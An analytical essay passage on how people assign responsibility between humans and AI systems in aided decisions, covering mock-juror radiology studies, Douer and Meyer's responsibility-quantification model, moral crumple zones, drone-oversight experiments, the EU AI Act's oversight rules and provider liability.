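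Participants also rated only the AI system's responsibility, so they may have assigned it more without feeling less responsible themselves. If the pattern is real, though, a user may feel less responsible because the system seemed to have good reasons, while an observer may hold her more responsible because she saw those reasons and could have questioned them.

### Telling jurors how often the system is wrong

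Error rates have had larger effects on judgments of the human, at least in one medical case. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested the effect of error rates in a 2025 study in the journal *NEJM AI*, with members of the public as mock jurors. In one case, 652 people judged a radiologist who had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other, 682 judged one who had missed a cancer in a patient who later died. The jurors decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care owed to the patient. A "no" counted as siding with the plaintiff, who represented the patient's side.

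The researchers randomly assigned jurors to one of five versions. The percentages come from *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

| What jurors read | Sided with plaintiff: brain bleed | Sided with plaintiff: cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI system involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; 1% of its "normal" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
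| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it; 50% of its "abnormal" results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When people weren't told the AI system's error rate, a system that made the same mistake as the radiologist did not significantly help her, but one that got it right hurt her. This agrees with *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, an experiment with 2,000 American adults, which found that accepting AI advice reduced a doctor's perceived liability. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that such evidence comes from lay jurors in the United States, whereas in some countries court-appointed experts determine liability. Those experts may know more about how often these systems fail.

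Jurors who learned the error rate were more lenient towards the radiologist. In the brain case, the proportion siding with the plaintiff fell by 16 percentage points when the AI system had also missed the bleed and by 24 when it had found it. In the cancer case, the falls were about 7 and 6 points. If the five groups were of similar size, neither of these smaller falls is large enough to rule out chance. The researchers suggest that jurors may have seen one outcome as more severe than the other. If so, an error rate might be a weaker defence when the harm is greater, but the cases also involved different diseases, so comparing them cannot test this.

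### Why the same rate can protect or expose the human

The false omission rate is the proportion of the system's "normal" results that are wrong, and the false discovery rate is the proportion of its "abnormal" results, or flags, that are wrong. For example, a hospital's AI system might read 1,000 brain scans, call 900 of them normal and flag the other 100. If 9 of the 900 and 50 of the 100 contain a bleed, the false omission rate is 9 in 900, or 1%, and the false discovery rate is 50 in 100, or 50%. These are the rates in the experiment.

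The system misses 9 of the 59 bleeds, or about 15%. A radiologist's lawyer could tell the jury that the system's "normal" results are right 99% of the time, while the patient's lawyer could say that it misses about one bleed in seven, and both statements would be true.

An error rate has different implications for the radiologist depending on whether she agreed with the system. Suppose the system labels a scan normal. She may accept this and miss a bleed, or she may overrule it, diagnose a bleed that isn't there, and withhold a drug the patient needs. The table compares false omission rates of 1 in 100 and 50 in 100.

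| The radiologist's mistake | 1 in 100 "normal" results is wrong | 50 in 100 are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts "normal" and misses a bleed | Protects her: such results are almost always right | Exposes her: she trusted a coin toss |
| Overrules "normal" and finds a bleed that isn't there | Exposes her: she needed a strong reason to disagree | Protects her: she had good reason for doubt |

Bernstein and colleagues tested only error rates that one would expect to help the radiologist. She either agreed with a system whose "normal" results were reliable or dismissed a flag from a system with many false alarms. If jurors had learned that only 1 in 100 flags was false, they would presumably have judged her more harshly for dismissing one.

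Bernstein's own explanation makes a different prediction. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), he suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic that gets everything right, and that learning otherwise makes them more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict it. If so, any reminder that AI makes mistakes should help the radiologist, even a false discovery rate of 1%. The results fit both explanations, because both predict leniency at the rates he used. In an interview with AJMC (2026), Bernstein said that informing people of error rates reduces a radiologist's liability, but if jurors reason as in the table, it does so only when the rates favour the radiologist.

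A false discovery rate of 50% also probably shouldn't excuse a radiologist who ignores a flag. In the imagined hospital, a flagged scan has an even chance of containing a bleed, compared with 1 in 100 for a scan the system calls normal. With a patient's life at risk, an even chance is a strong reason to look again. A juror who hears only that the system is "wrong half the time" may conclude that its flags are worthless. The radiologist's best defence would be that she did look again carefully and still saw nothing. The order in which she and the system read the scan may affect whether jurors believe her.

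The verdicts concern only the radiologist, so they don't show how jurors divided responsibility. Jurors who excused her may have blamed the provider or the hospital, or thought the missed bleed was nobody's fault. The five versions also varied what jurors knew about the system's errors, but not whether the radiologist knew the error rate. She might have dismissed a flag because she knew that half of them were false, but if she didn't know this, jurors who excused her because of it would be crediting her with knowledge she lacked.

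## How much the human actually contributed to the decision

Jurors who excuse a radiologist because half of an AI system's flags are false may be judging her fairly or too leniently. We need a standard for how responsible she was to tell which. One possible standard is how much the human's own judgement shaped the decisions. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a way to calculate this. The model measures causal responsibility, not moral fault, so someone can have a large share in a bad outcome without having done anything wrong.

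### Contribution as leftover uncertainty

Douer and Meyer treat a person's contribution to a decision as the uncertainty that remains about it once the AI system's recommendation is known. Suppose a loan officer approves half of all applications. Someone who doesn't know the recommendation can expect to guess her next decision correctly only half the time. Someone who knows it can guess better, and the more closely she follows the recommendations, the better they can guess. If she always follows them, no uncertainty remains, so by this measure she contributes nothing.

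They measure uncertainty by entropy, a quantity from information theory. To calculate it, one multiplies each outcome's probability by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, adds the results and reverses the sign. Two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. Two outcomes with probabilities of 90% and 10% have an entropy of 0.47 bits.

When the human has the final word, the formula is:

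Human's share = H(X | Y) / H(X)

Here X is the human's action and Y is the system's output. H(X) is the total uncertainty about the action, and H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty left once the output is known. The top line also equals H(X, Y) − H(Y), the joint entropy of the action and the output minus the entropy of the output. (Two of Douer and Meyer's later papers misprint the subtracted term as H(X).)

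The table applies the formula to five loan officers. The system recommends approval for half of the applicants and is right 90% of the time, and its errors are equally common in both directions. The total uncertainty about each officer's action is 1 bit, so her share equals the remaining uncertainty.

| What the officer does | Her share | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the system | 0 | 90% |
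| Always does the opposite | 0 | 10% |
| Departs from it at random in 10% of cases, whatever it recommends | 0.47 | 82% |
| Departs from it in 10% of cases, exactly those it gets wrong | 0.47 | 100% |
| Ignores it and tosses a coin | 1 | 50% |

If a person randomly changes 10% of the decisions, her share is 0.47 rather than 0.10, because nobody can predict which ones she will change. If she randomly changed 1%, her share would be 0.08.

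Oddly, random overriding counts as a contribution. The third and fourth officers have the same share, although one overrides good recommendations and the other corrects every error. The officer with the coin has full responsibility for decisions she gave no thought to. Anyone who knows the recommendation can predict what the officer who always does the opposite will do, so she has no responsibility, even though she gets nine decisions in ten wrong.

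Douer and Meyer calculate the human's share of a decision in two ways. The theoretical share assumes a perfectly rational person, who departs from the system only when her own information gives her a reason to. The measured share is based on how people actually behave, so someone who departs from the system carelessly can get the same share as someone who does so with insight. Interpreting the measured share therefore requires a second figure, such as the proportion of correct decisions.

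The share is also an average over many decisions, and Douer and Meyer warn that it does not show who was responsible for a particular one. If an officer who follows the system 99% of the time rejects one good applicant against its advice, her choice determines the outcome for that applicant.

The counterfactual pivotality model is an alternative measure that does apply to single events. It gives each party a responsibility of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes to the situation that would make that party's action decisive. In a committee of three that votes unanimously, one other member would have to switch to make a given member's vote decisive, so N is 1 and each member's responsibility is 1/2. An officer with the final word is always decisive, so N is 0 and her responsibility is 1, even if she signs everything. Douer and Meyer's formula gives the same officer a share of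 0. An observer who blames her heavily is too harsh if responsibility depends on her average influence, but not if it depends on whether she could have changed the result.

### Where knowledge and stakes come in

Douer and Meyer's main example is a weapon system that classifies objects as targets or not, while a human decides whether to fire. They assume the human and the machine detect different properties of the object, such as its appearance and the electromagnetic signals it emits. Information that only the human has gives her a reason to depart from the system, and the better that information is, the larger her share. If the machine is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from other objects, her theoretical share falls below 20%. If they are equally able, her share is about 40–60% when both are good and 60–80% when both are poor, because a poor system gives her little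 reason to set aside even her own shaky judgement.

Knowing more about a system can raise or lower a user's causal contribution to a decision. A rational user who learns that a system is excellent will rely on it more, which lowers her contribution. Ruth, the dermatologist who read that the clinic's system misjudges fingernails, has a reason to overrule it on fingernails, and doing so would raise her contribution. So informed users may be better placed to prevent harm, but they do not necessarily contribute more to the decisions.

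Stakes enter through the costs of the two kinds of error. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, used a task in which participants inspect factory items, 40% of them defective. They gain a point for every correct decision, lose one for rejecting an intact item, and lose two for accepting a defective one. The best threshold for rejecting an item, without help from a system, is:

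(0.6 / 0.4) × (2 / 3) = 1

The first fraction compares how common intact and defective items are. The second compares the points at stake in judging each, which are 2 for an intact item (+1 if right, −1 if wrong) and 3 for a defective one (+1 if right, −2 if wrong). A threshold of 1 means the inspector should reject an item whenever its appearance is more typical of defective items than of intact ones. If the penalty for missing a defect were 5 points, the threshold would drop to 0.5, and the inspector should reject items on weaker evidence.

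Multiplying every gain and loss by ten would leave the threshold at 1, so in this model higher stakes change the human's share only if they change how bad one error is relative to the other. Even then, the share depends mostly on whether the user and the system's designers weigh the errors differently. A radiologist who considers a missed bleed much worse than the designers did should overrule many of the system's "normal" results, however accurate it is. The model leaves out effort, though, and people who know a life is at risk may look harder.

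### Testing the model on students

To test these predictions, Douer and Meyer recruited 60 students at Tel Aviv University, most in engineering. The factory items were rectangles on a screen. Defective ones tended to be taller, but the heights overlapped, so nobody could classify them perfectly. A small square beside the rectangle turned red if a classification system judged the item defective and green if it did not. The students then accepted or rejected the item and learned whether they were right.

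The researchers made half of the students less able to classify the items by changing how much the heights overlapped. All the students used two systems, one that classified about 69% of items correctly and another that classified 87% correctly. They did 100 trials with each system, and the first 50 were mainly for practice.

A second experiment gave 30 other students the harder version of the task and two accurate systems. One weighed errors the same way the students' scoring did. The other was much more cautious, as if the penalty for missing a defect were 99 points instead of 2. It caught nearly every defect but also flagged 65% of the intact items, so only about half of its red signals were right.

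After using each system, students rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with statements about how much they had relied on it. Douer and Meyer turned these ratings into a score for how responsible each student felt.

| Student's ability | System | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt responsibility (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Low | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
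| High | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| High | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Low (second experiment) | Accurate | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Low (second experiment) | Accurate but very cautious | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Across the six rows, the correlation between predicted and measured share is 0.98, and the correlation between measured share and felt responsibility is 0.94. Both are based on six averages from conditions chosen to be far apart, so they do not show that the model can predict how any one student behaves. A correlation can also be high when some predictions are far off. For example, students with low ability should have left nearly everything to the accurate system, but their measured share was almost four times the predicted one.

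That extra contribution made the students' results worse. In the first experiment, they made more mistakes with the accurate system's help than the system would have made alone. They would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the colour of the square, which would have made their share 0. Douer and Meyer conclude that the students overestimated their own ability.

Felt responsibility also depended less on what the students had done than on how good they thought the system was. In a statistical model of the first experiment, beliefs about the system explained more of the link between predicted and felt responsibility than the students' measured contribution did. But the students gave their ratings after the task, so the analysis cannot show whether they judged the system or their own responsibility first.

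### Users and the people watching them

Douer and Meyer (2020) added observers in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*. They paired 60 engineering students and had one student in each pair, the actor, do the harder version of the task while the other sat behind and watched. Both then rated the actor's contribution on the same scale.

| | Less accurate system | Accurate system |
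|---|---|---|
| Actor's predicted share | 69% | 12% |
| Actor's measured share | 81% | 49% |
| Actors' rating of their own responsibility (1–7) | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Observers' rating of the actor's responsibility (1–7) | 4.2 | 3.1 |

Overall, observers did not rate actors as more responsible than actors rated themselves. But the quality of the system changed observers' ratings by only 1.1 points, compared with 2.0 points for actors' own ratings. With the accurate system, observers rated actors 0.6 points more responsible than actors rated themselves. Douer and Meyer suggest that a more distant observer, such as a manager, might be even more biased and hold people responsible for bad outcomes when those people had been right to trust the system.

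The experiment offers only limited support for this. The researchers predicted that observers would overrate the actor's responsibility mainly with the less accurate system, but observers' ratings with that system were slightly lower than actors'. They describe the two groups' ratings with the accurate system as similar, and the experiment did not include a distant observer. However, they mention an earlier study of a factory control room, in which managers held operators more responsible for bad outcomes than the model justified.

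Whether observers overrated the actor also depends on the comparison. A crude conversion of the seven-point ratings into percentages puts the actors' rating with the accurate system at 25% and the observers' at 35%. The observers' rating was closer than the actors' to the measured share of 49%, but further from the predicted share of 12%, which is what the actors should have contributed.

Both groups rated statements about whether the actor had relied on the system, not about blame, and the worst possible outcome was a misclassified rectangle. The 2019 experiments included one statement closer to the everyday idea of responsibility, that a human aided by the system "remains responsible for the classification process". In the first experiment, students with low ability rated this statement 4.3 for the accurate system, although they rated their own contribution with that system 2.5. The two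 scores come from different statements, so they are not strictly comparable. Still, the students may have thought that a person can remain responsible for work to which she contributes very little.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a moral crumple zone as a person who bears moral and legal responsibility for a system they had little control over. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in some automated systems, the human absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technology. *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a 2026 work on crisis technology, gives the example of an operator blamed for approving a triage category they had no means of checking.

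One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and its other readings misled the operators into thinking there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps. This made the accident much worse. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish does not deny that the operators' actions contributed, but she argues that this account hid the part played by the designers of the control room, by regulators, and by managers who had let known faults continue.

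Three Mile Island fits her concept of the moral crumple zone, but not a simple version in which the blamed person contributed little to the outcome. The operators had a large influence that night because they overrode the automatic safety system, but they lacked the information to use that influence well. Someone can therefore end up in a moral crumple zone through ignorance as well as powerlessness. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), on military teams of humans and AI systems, makes a similar distinction between operators who understand the situation but feel like cogs in the machine and operators who have too little time or the wrong information.

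Douer and Meyer cite Elish's idea to explain why their results matter. Their experiments support one part of it, that a person can make the final decision and still contribute little, but they do not show that observers then blame that person unfairly. In the lending studies, people held an employee more responsible when the employee's teammate was an AI than when it was a human. Those studies measured responsibility for harm, but not what the employee had contributed.

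*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* is the most direct test. Participants read about Robyn, whose partially automated car crashes, and rated from 0 to 100 how responsible she, the car and its manufacturer were. They also rated how aware she would have been of the situation and whether she could have taken control in time. They recognised that automation had made her less able to avoid the crash, but still blamed her more than the car or its manufacturer. This is close to what Elish describes. Participants may still have made some allowance for Robyn's situation, since they might have blamed the driver of an ordinary car even more.

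Other experiments suggest that people do not automatically blame the nearest human. In the three studies of *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), participants gave machine drivers substantial blame, often as much as human drivers in similar roles. Meier and colleagues similarly found that violating a norm adds as much blame for machines as for humans.

In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants judged the supervisor of a supervised AI system more responsible than the supervisor of a fully autonomous one. That is reasonable if the supervisor can intervene. But if people respond to an employee's job title and not to what the job lets her do, a company could shift blame onto her by calling her a supervisor. An experiment could test whether people respond to the title alone by keeping it the same and varying whether the supervisor has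 the time and information to correct the system.

### Owing care despite a small share

A defender of blaming the human can reply that people have a duty to take care, however much or little they contributed to the outcome. Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a woman pushing her bicycle across an Arizona road in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) treats the driver as a moral crumple zone and points out that the automated system had also failed to recognise the victim. But the company employed a safety driver to take over when the system failed, so the system's failure cannot excuse her by itself. Excusing her would also require arguing that nobody in her position could have been expected to react in time.

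The reply is strongest when a person's share is small because they neglected the task. People who share a task with an automated system can feel less responsible for it. *Check the box!*, a study of AI-based personnel selection, gives this as one reason why users rely on such systems too readily. A recruiter who stops reading applications and accepts every recommendation reduces her measured share to 0. It would be perverse if this also removed her responsibility for wrongly rejecting people.

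Porter and colleagues ask whether a person's role expects too much of her or gives her conflicting duties, whether she could practically have acted differently, and whether she understood the situation well enough. They consider it unfair to hold her morally responsible if she could not have acted differently or did not understand the situation well enough.

Comparing the theoretical share with the measured one helps to apply these tests. Suppose all three staff at the skin clinic approve every result, so each has a measured share of 0. Omar can recognise a melanoma under a fingernail and the system often cannot, so a careful person with his skill and time would often overrule it on such photographs. His theoretical share on those photographs is therefore high, and the gap between the two shares reflects what he neglected to do. Nadia cannot tell a melanoma from a bruise, so her theoretical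 share is close to 0 and there is no gap to blame her for.

Ruth has Omar's skill but only a minute per patient. The model doesn't account for time, so someone applying it would have to treat the time limit as a loss of ability, which lowers her theoretical share towards Nadia's. The model also counts only her decisions about photographs. If she warns the clinic's director that a minute is too short and he does nothing, her share stays the same, even though she has acted with the care required of her.

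## What the findings imply for the design of human oversight

Attribution studies describe whom people hold responsible. Deciding who should have a duty also requires a judgment about what is fair or which arrangement would prevent the most harm. Suppose a survey found that most people would blame Nadia, the untrained nurse, for the melanoma that the clinic's system missed. The clinic could expect complaints about her, but the survey would not give it a better reason to hold her responsible for the error or to make checking the system her job.

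People's reactions still matter for designing oversight, because jurors decide real cases and people act on the blame they expect. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird notes that a radiologist who disagrees with an AI system and turns out to be wrong will have the disagreement used against her. This gives her a reason to go along with the system even when she doubts it, and patients face follow-up tests and worry as a result. Hospitals can use studies of blame to identify this incentive, but such studies can't establish whether the radiologist deserves the blame.

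### Understanding the situation and being able to change it

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for holding an overseer morally responsible. Someone overseeing an autonomous drone must understand why it crashes and how she could have prevented it, and she must have caused the crash or contributed to it. These are versions of the knowledge and control conditions that go back to Aristotle. But contributing is too weak a condition for designing oversight, because an overseer needs the power to change the outcome. Someone who presses the only button that works has contributed to whatever follows, but she could not have made it turn out differently.

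Safeguards can take away an overseer's power to choose. Faas and colleagues asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten short flights. In each flight the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and the overseer had seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. An AI system greyed out actions it classed as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from, depending on the group. A correct action was always available in the first nine flights. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one crash.

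People with only one available action felt less responsible than people in each of the other groups. They also felt that they had known less and had done less to cause the crash. Having two, four or six actions made no significant difference to how responsible people felt. In this experiment, the safeguard improved decisions only when it left one action, so the restriction that made the drone safer also reduced the overseer's sense of responsibility.

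Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options as long as a meaningful choice remains. They also warn against pseudo-choices, which look like choices but give the overseer no real influence. Their own study included one on its tenth flight, when no action could have saved the drone. People who had several actions to choose from still felt more responsible than people who had only one. The appearance of choice may explain this, but the people with several options had also made more wrong decisions on earlier flights, and may have been thinking of those when they rated their own responsibility.

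The experiment leaves open where the responsibility went. The abstract reports that ratings of the AI system did not change, but the results include a significant difference between the groups with one and six actions, whose direction is unclear. Ratings of the developer did not differ significantly. Participants were judging themselves, so an outside observer might still blame the person at the controls. They were also working in a simulation where nobody could get hurt, and the stakes were the same for every group.

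If the safeguard prevents crashes, the overseer being less responsible is not a reason to remove it. Whoever chose which actions to grey out made part of the decision in advance and can answer for that part. The danger is that an organisation will restrict the overseer's choices but still treat her as the person in charge.

### How closely the human reviews the case

Bernstein, Baird and colleagues tested another feature of oversight in a study in *Nature Health*, using the stroke case from their research on error rates. According to Penn State, 282 mock jurors read that an AI system had correctly flagged a brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, she read the scan once, after the system had flagged it. In the other, she read it both before and after seeing the system's result.

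Nearly 75% of jurors thought the radiologist had breached her duty of care when she read the scan once, compared with 53% when she read it twice. If the groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 11 to 33 percentage points. In the team's earlier experiment, 73% thought she had breached her duty when the AI system had found the bleed, and 56% when there was no AI system. These comparisons across separate samples suggest that a second reading removes the extra liability created by the AI's flag but does little to reduce the liability for missing a bleed.

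Jurors did not hold it against the radiologist that she read the scan twice and missed the bleed both times, which suggests that they were judging her care as well as the result. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* reports another interpretation, that a single reading may look like passive deference to the machine. But the radiologist had contradicted the machine, so a single reading may instead have looked like a hasty dismissal of a warning.

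The two versions differ in how often the radiologist read the scan and in whether she formed an opinion before seeing the system's result. A version in which she read it twice after the flag would separate these two factors. AJMC (2026) notes that it is also unknown whether a second reading would protect her if the system had missed the bleed too. The experiment measured verdicts rather than accuracy. The researchers expect that reading the scan first would stop the system's answer from anchoring the radiologist's own, but they present this as theory, and the extra reading may take more time.

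Patients may complain about the hospital as well as the doctor. *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports two studies of how people respond to a hospital after a patient is harmed. In the first, 299 participants held the hospital most responsible when an AI system had acted alone (5.80), less when it had worked with a doctor (5.10), and least when a doctor had acted alone (4.67).

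The second study, with 602 people, divided collaboration into three kinds. In autonomous collaboration, the AI system does the main task and the doctor has limited oversight. In sequential collaboration, the system produces a result, which the doctor reviews or builds on. In interactive collaboration, the doctor makes an independent assessment and combines it with the system's. The table gives average ratings of the hospital's responsibility and of how likely participants were to complain or take legal action.

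| Who made the diagnosis | Hospital's responsibility | Complaint | Legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system alone | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.62 |
| Autonomous collaboration | 5.68 | 5.49 | 4.64 |
| Sequential collaboration | 5.38 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
| Interactive collaboration | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.09 |
| Doctor alone | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.72 |

The hospital benefited little from having a doctor review the AI system's result afterwards. Ratings of responsibility, complaints and legal action for this sequential collaboration did not differ significantly from those for the AI system alone. Interactive collaboration brought responsibility and complaints close to the level for a doctor alone. The result for legal action is less clear, because the interactive rating falls between the other two and does not differ significantly from either (p = .068 and .168).

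The radiology and hospital studies both support having the doctor form her own view rather than only react to the system's. However, Choi and colleagues asked only about the hospital's responsibility. The responsibility it shed may have shifted to the doctor, in which case involving her more closely would protect the hospital by exposing her to more blame.

Participants also had only a description of the workflow. Cambridge Judge Business School, where one of the researchers works, says that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process. A hospital might gain the same goodwill by rewriting its leaflets without changing doctors' schedules to give them time to review scans, but it could lose that goodwill if a lawsuit revealed how little time a doctor had spent on one.

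### What European law requires

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act turns several of these conditions into legal duties. They apply to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many that score people's credit or screen job applicants. Article 14 requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. She must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

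Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the Act also requires, with some exceptions, that two qualified people separately confirm a match before the organisation acts on it.

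These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but amendments that entered into force on 27 July postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will now start on 2 December 2027 for systems used in sensitive areas listed in the Act, such as lending and recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

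The Act makes the provider and the deployer responsible for enabling the overseer to do her job. A bank that gave its loan officer a credit-scoring system but neither training nor the authority to reject its results would be breaking the law, regardless of whether observers held the officer responsible. But the Act does not set a minimum time for reviewing a case or specify how a court should divide compensation after an error. Faas and colleagues argue that oversight consisting of pseudo-choices should not satisfy the Act, but regulators will have to decide how much choice an overseer must have.

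### Requiring a human signature

Many organisations already have a person approve what an AI system produces. Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* draws on a survey of American business leaders and employees. According to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, a Vietnamese newspaper article on the findings, 48% of the managers let AI do work but required human approval before it took effect, 35% used AI for suggestions or drafts, and 17% let it act autonomously, with monitoring or spot checks.

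The argument for requiring a person to approve high-stakes decisions is that somebody should be answerable for them. That is reasonable, and a signature does identify someone, though not whoever decided how many cases the reviewer must sign in a day. But the reviewer can fairly answer for the result only if she has judged the case for herself. If she sees only the system's conclusion, or has only a few seconds to approve it, she has judged very little, and requiring her to sign anyway creates what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

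Requiring a person's approval provides someone to answer for errors, but it may also lead to more of them. Bernstein told AJMC that an AI system's mistakes can lead radiologists into errors they would not have made without it. The students in Douer and Meyer's study had the opposite problem and overruled an accurate system too often.

One argument for requiring an overseer's signature is that people check more carefully when they expect to answer for mistakes. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people made fewer errors from over-relying on an automated aid when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. An employer who holds an overseer accountable mainly for speed should not expect the same benefit.

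An experiment by Emma Wiles of Boston University and colleagues suggests that how an organisation describes its AI can also affect how well managers catch its errors. According to SUCCESS's *Why Treating AI Like an Employee Backfires at Work* (2026), 1,261 managers had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors, and the analysis used 813 responses. The managers read that the documents came from an AI tool, a human colleague named Alex, or an AI team member named Alex-3. Overall, the labels made little difference. But among managers whose companies already list AI agents on their organisation charts, describing the AI as an employee instead of a tool reduced error detection by about 16%, according to HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*.

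This result comes from a subgroup that was probably small. About 23% of the managers worked at such companies, and if the same was true of the usable responses, only about 60 people in the subgroup saw each label. The experiment also varied the label, not whether managers would have to answer for errors, so it is only indirect evidence about accountability. When an additional review was free, 98% of managers in the control group asked for one, but only 45% did when it had a cost. Support for extra checks in approval rules may likewise fall when the checks take up people's own time.

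Requiring signatures only for high-stakes decisions would at least give reviewers more time for each one. A loan officer who must approve 600 applications in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each. If the bank requires her approval only for the 60 with the highest stakes, she has eight minutes. The other 540 applications then get no human review, and the manager who set the limit should answer for that. The argument for signatures is sound if the organisation also gives reviewers the time, information and authority to make their signatures meaningful.

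### Training the overseer

Training should help if it teaches overseers where the system fails, and if they can recognise those failures and are free to act on them. At the skin clinic, Omar's course did no good because he never read the notes, and Ruth's warning was little use without the time to act on it.

Ruth's case is also the best objection to training. If observers expect more of people who know more, a clinic that trains its staff without changing their schedules exposes them to more blame and leaves patients no safer. Whether a trained overseer ends up worse off depends on how many errors the training prevents. Suppose observers would rate an untrained overseer's responsibility for each missed error at 40 out of 100 and a trained overseer's at 70. If these ratings are added across errors, the trained overseer ends up with less total responsibility only if training prevents more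 than about 43% of the errors they would otherwise have missed.

| | Errors missed in a year | Rating for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without training | 10 | 40 | 400 |
| After effective training | 4 | 70 | 280 |
| After weak training | 8 | 70 | 560 |

Adding up blame is crude, but it shows that an overseer can face more blame for each error but less overall. With these numbers, training reduces her total only if it prevents more than about 43% of the errors she used to miss. A course that prevents fewer may still be worth having, since even the weak one saves two patients from a missed cancer. The employer would then owe the overseer some protection, such as insurance or a written limit on what she can be held responsible for.

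Observers may not excuse overseers who avoid training so that they can plead ignorance. In the bank-hacking experiment, participants blamed a developer who never ran the safety tests about as much as one who ran them and ignored the results.

Managers may also overestimate how well they have prepared their staff. Business Wire's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026) reports that 78% of leaders in the Wharton survey thought employees received adequate AI training, but only 56% of entry- and mid-level employees agreed. The question was about AI training in general, so the gap for oversight training could be larger or smaller. An employer could test whether an oversight course works by mixing known errors into the overseer's ordinary cases and counting how many she catches before and after the course.

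### Making providers answer for more

The third proposal is to hold providers to a higher standard when the subject is important, as Tsumura and Yamada's participants already seem to do. IT Brew's *Who's accountable when there's an AI disaster?* (2025) quotes similar advice from the AI risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American government agency. The framework suggests that when severe consequences are possible, such as when life and liberty are at stake, developers consider adjusting their transparency and accountability practices in proportion.

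This can improve AI systems only if the provider is able to prevent the failures and the extra responsibility gives it enough reason to do so. Suppose that adding photographs of fingernails to the clinic system's training data would cost the provider £200,000 and prevent £500,000 of harm to patients. If its contract requires it to pay 30% of any compensation, the provider saves £150,000 by fixing the fault, which is less than the fix costs. If it must pay 50%, it saves £250,000 by fixing the fault and has a financial reason to do so.

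The objection to making the provider pay for all the harm is that someone else may be able to prevent it more cheaply. The clinic might be able to prevent it by spending £50,000 on longer appointments for patients with nail problems, but it would have no financial reason to do so if the provider paid. The importance of the subject doesn't determine which of them should act, and importance is not the same as risk. A better rule for providers would refer to the harm they can foresee and the precautions they can take.

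Providers can also pass extra responsibility on to customers, for instance by requiring them to have a person confirm every result. Accounting Today's *Who is ultimately responsible for an organization's AI* reports a survey by Avalara, a tax software company, in which 42% of contracts for AI agents shared liability between vendor and customer, 38% made the vendor fully liable for the agent's errors, and 17% gave the vendor minimal accountability. A court or regulator that wants providers to improve their systems would have to limit how much responsibility they can transfer by contract.

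### Managers disagree about who answers

Organisations often haven't settled the question internally either. In the Wharton survey, business leaders said who should answer for a consequential error by an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own. About a quarter named the employee using the agent, a quarter that employee's manager, and a similar share the company's risk team, according to Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* Around 10% named the vendor, and about as many were unsure. Jeremy Korst, one of the researchers, told Bloomberg that when he asks senior leaders about this, they most often say they had never thought about it.

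Entrepreneur describes an error at a large American retailer that shows why people might disagree about who is responsible. An employee using AI to automate customer emails made a mistake in the instructions, and the system sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 people in under six hours. But someone else may have let the system send emails without a check, and the company would have had a much smaller problem if it had capped the first batch at a hundred.

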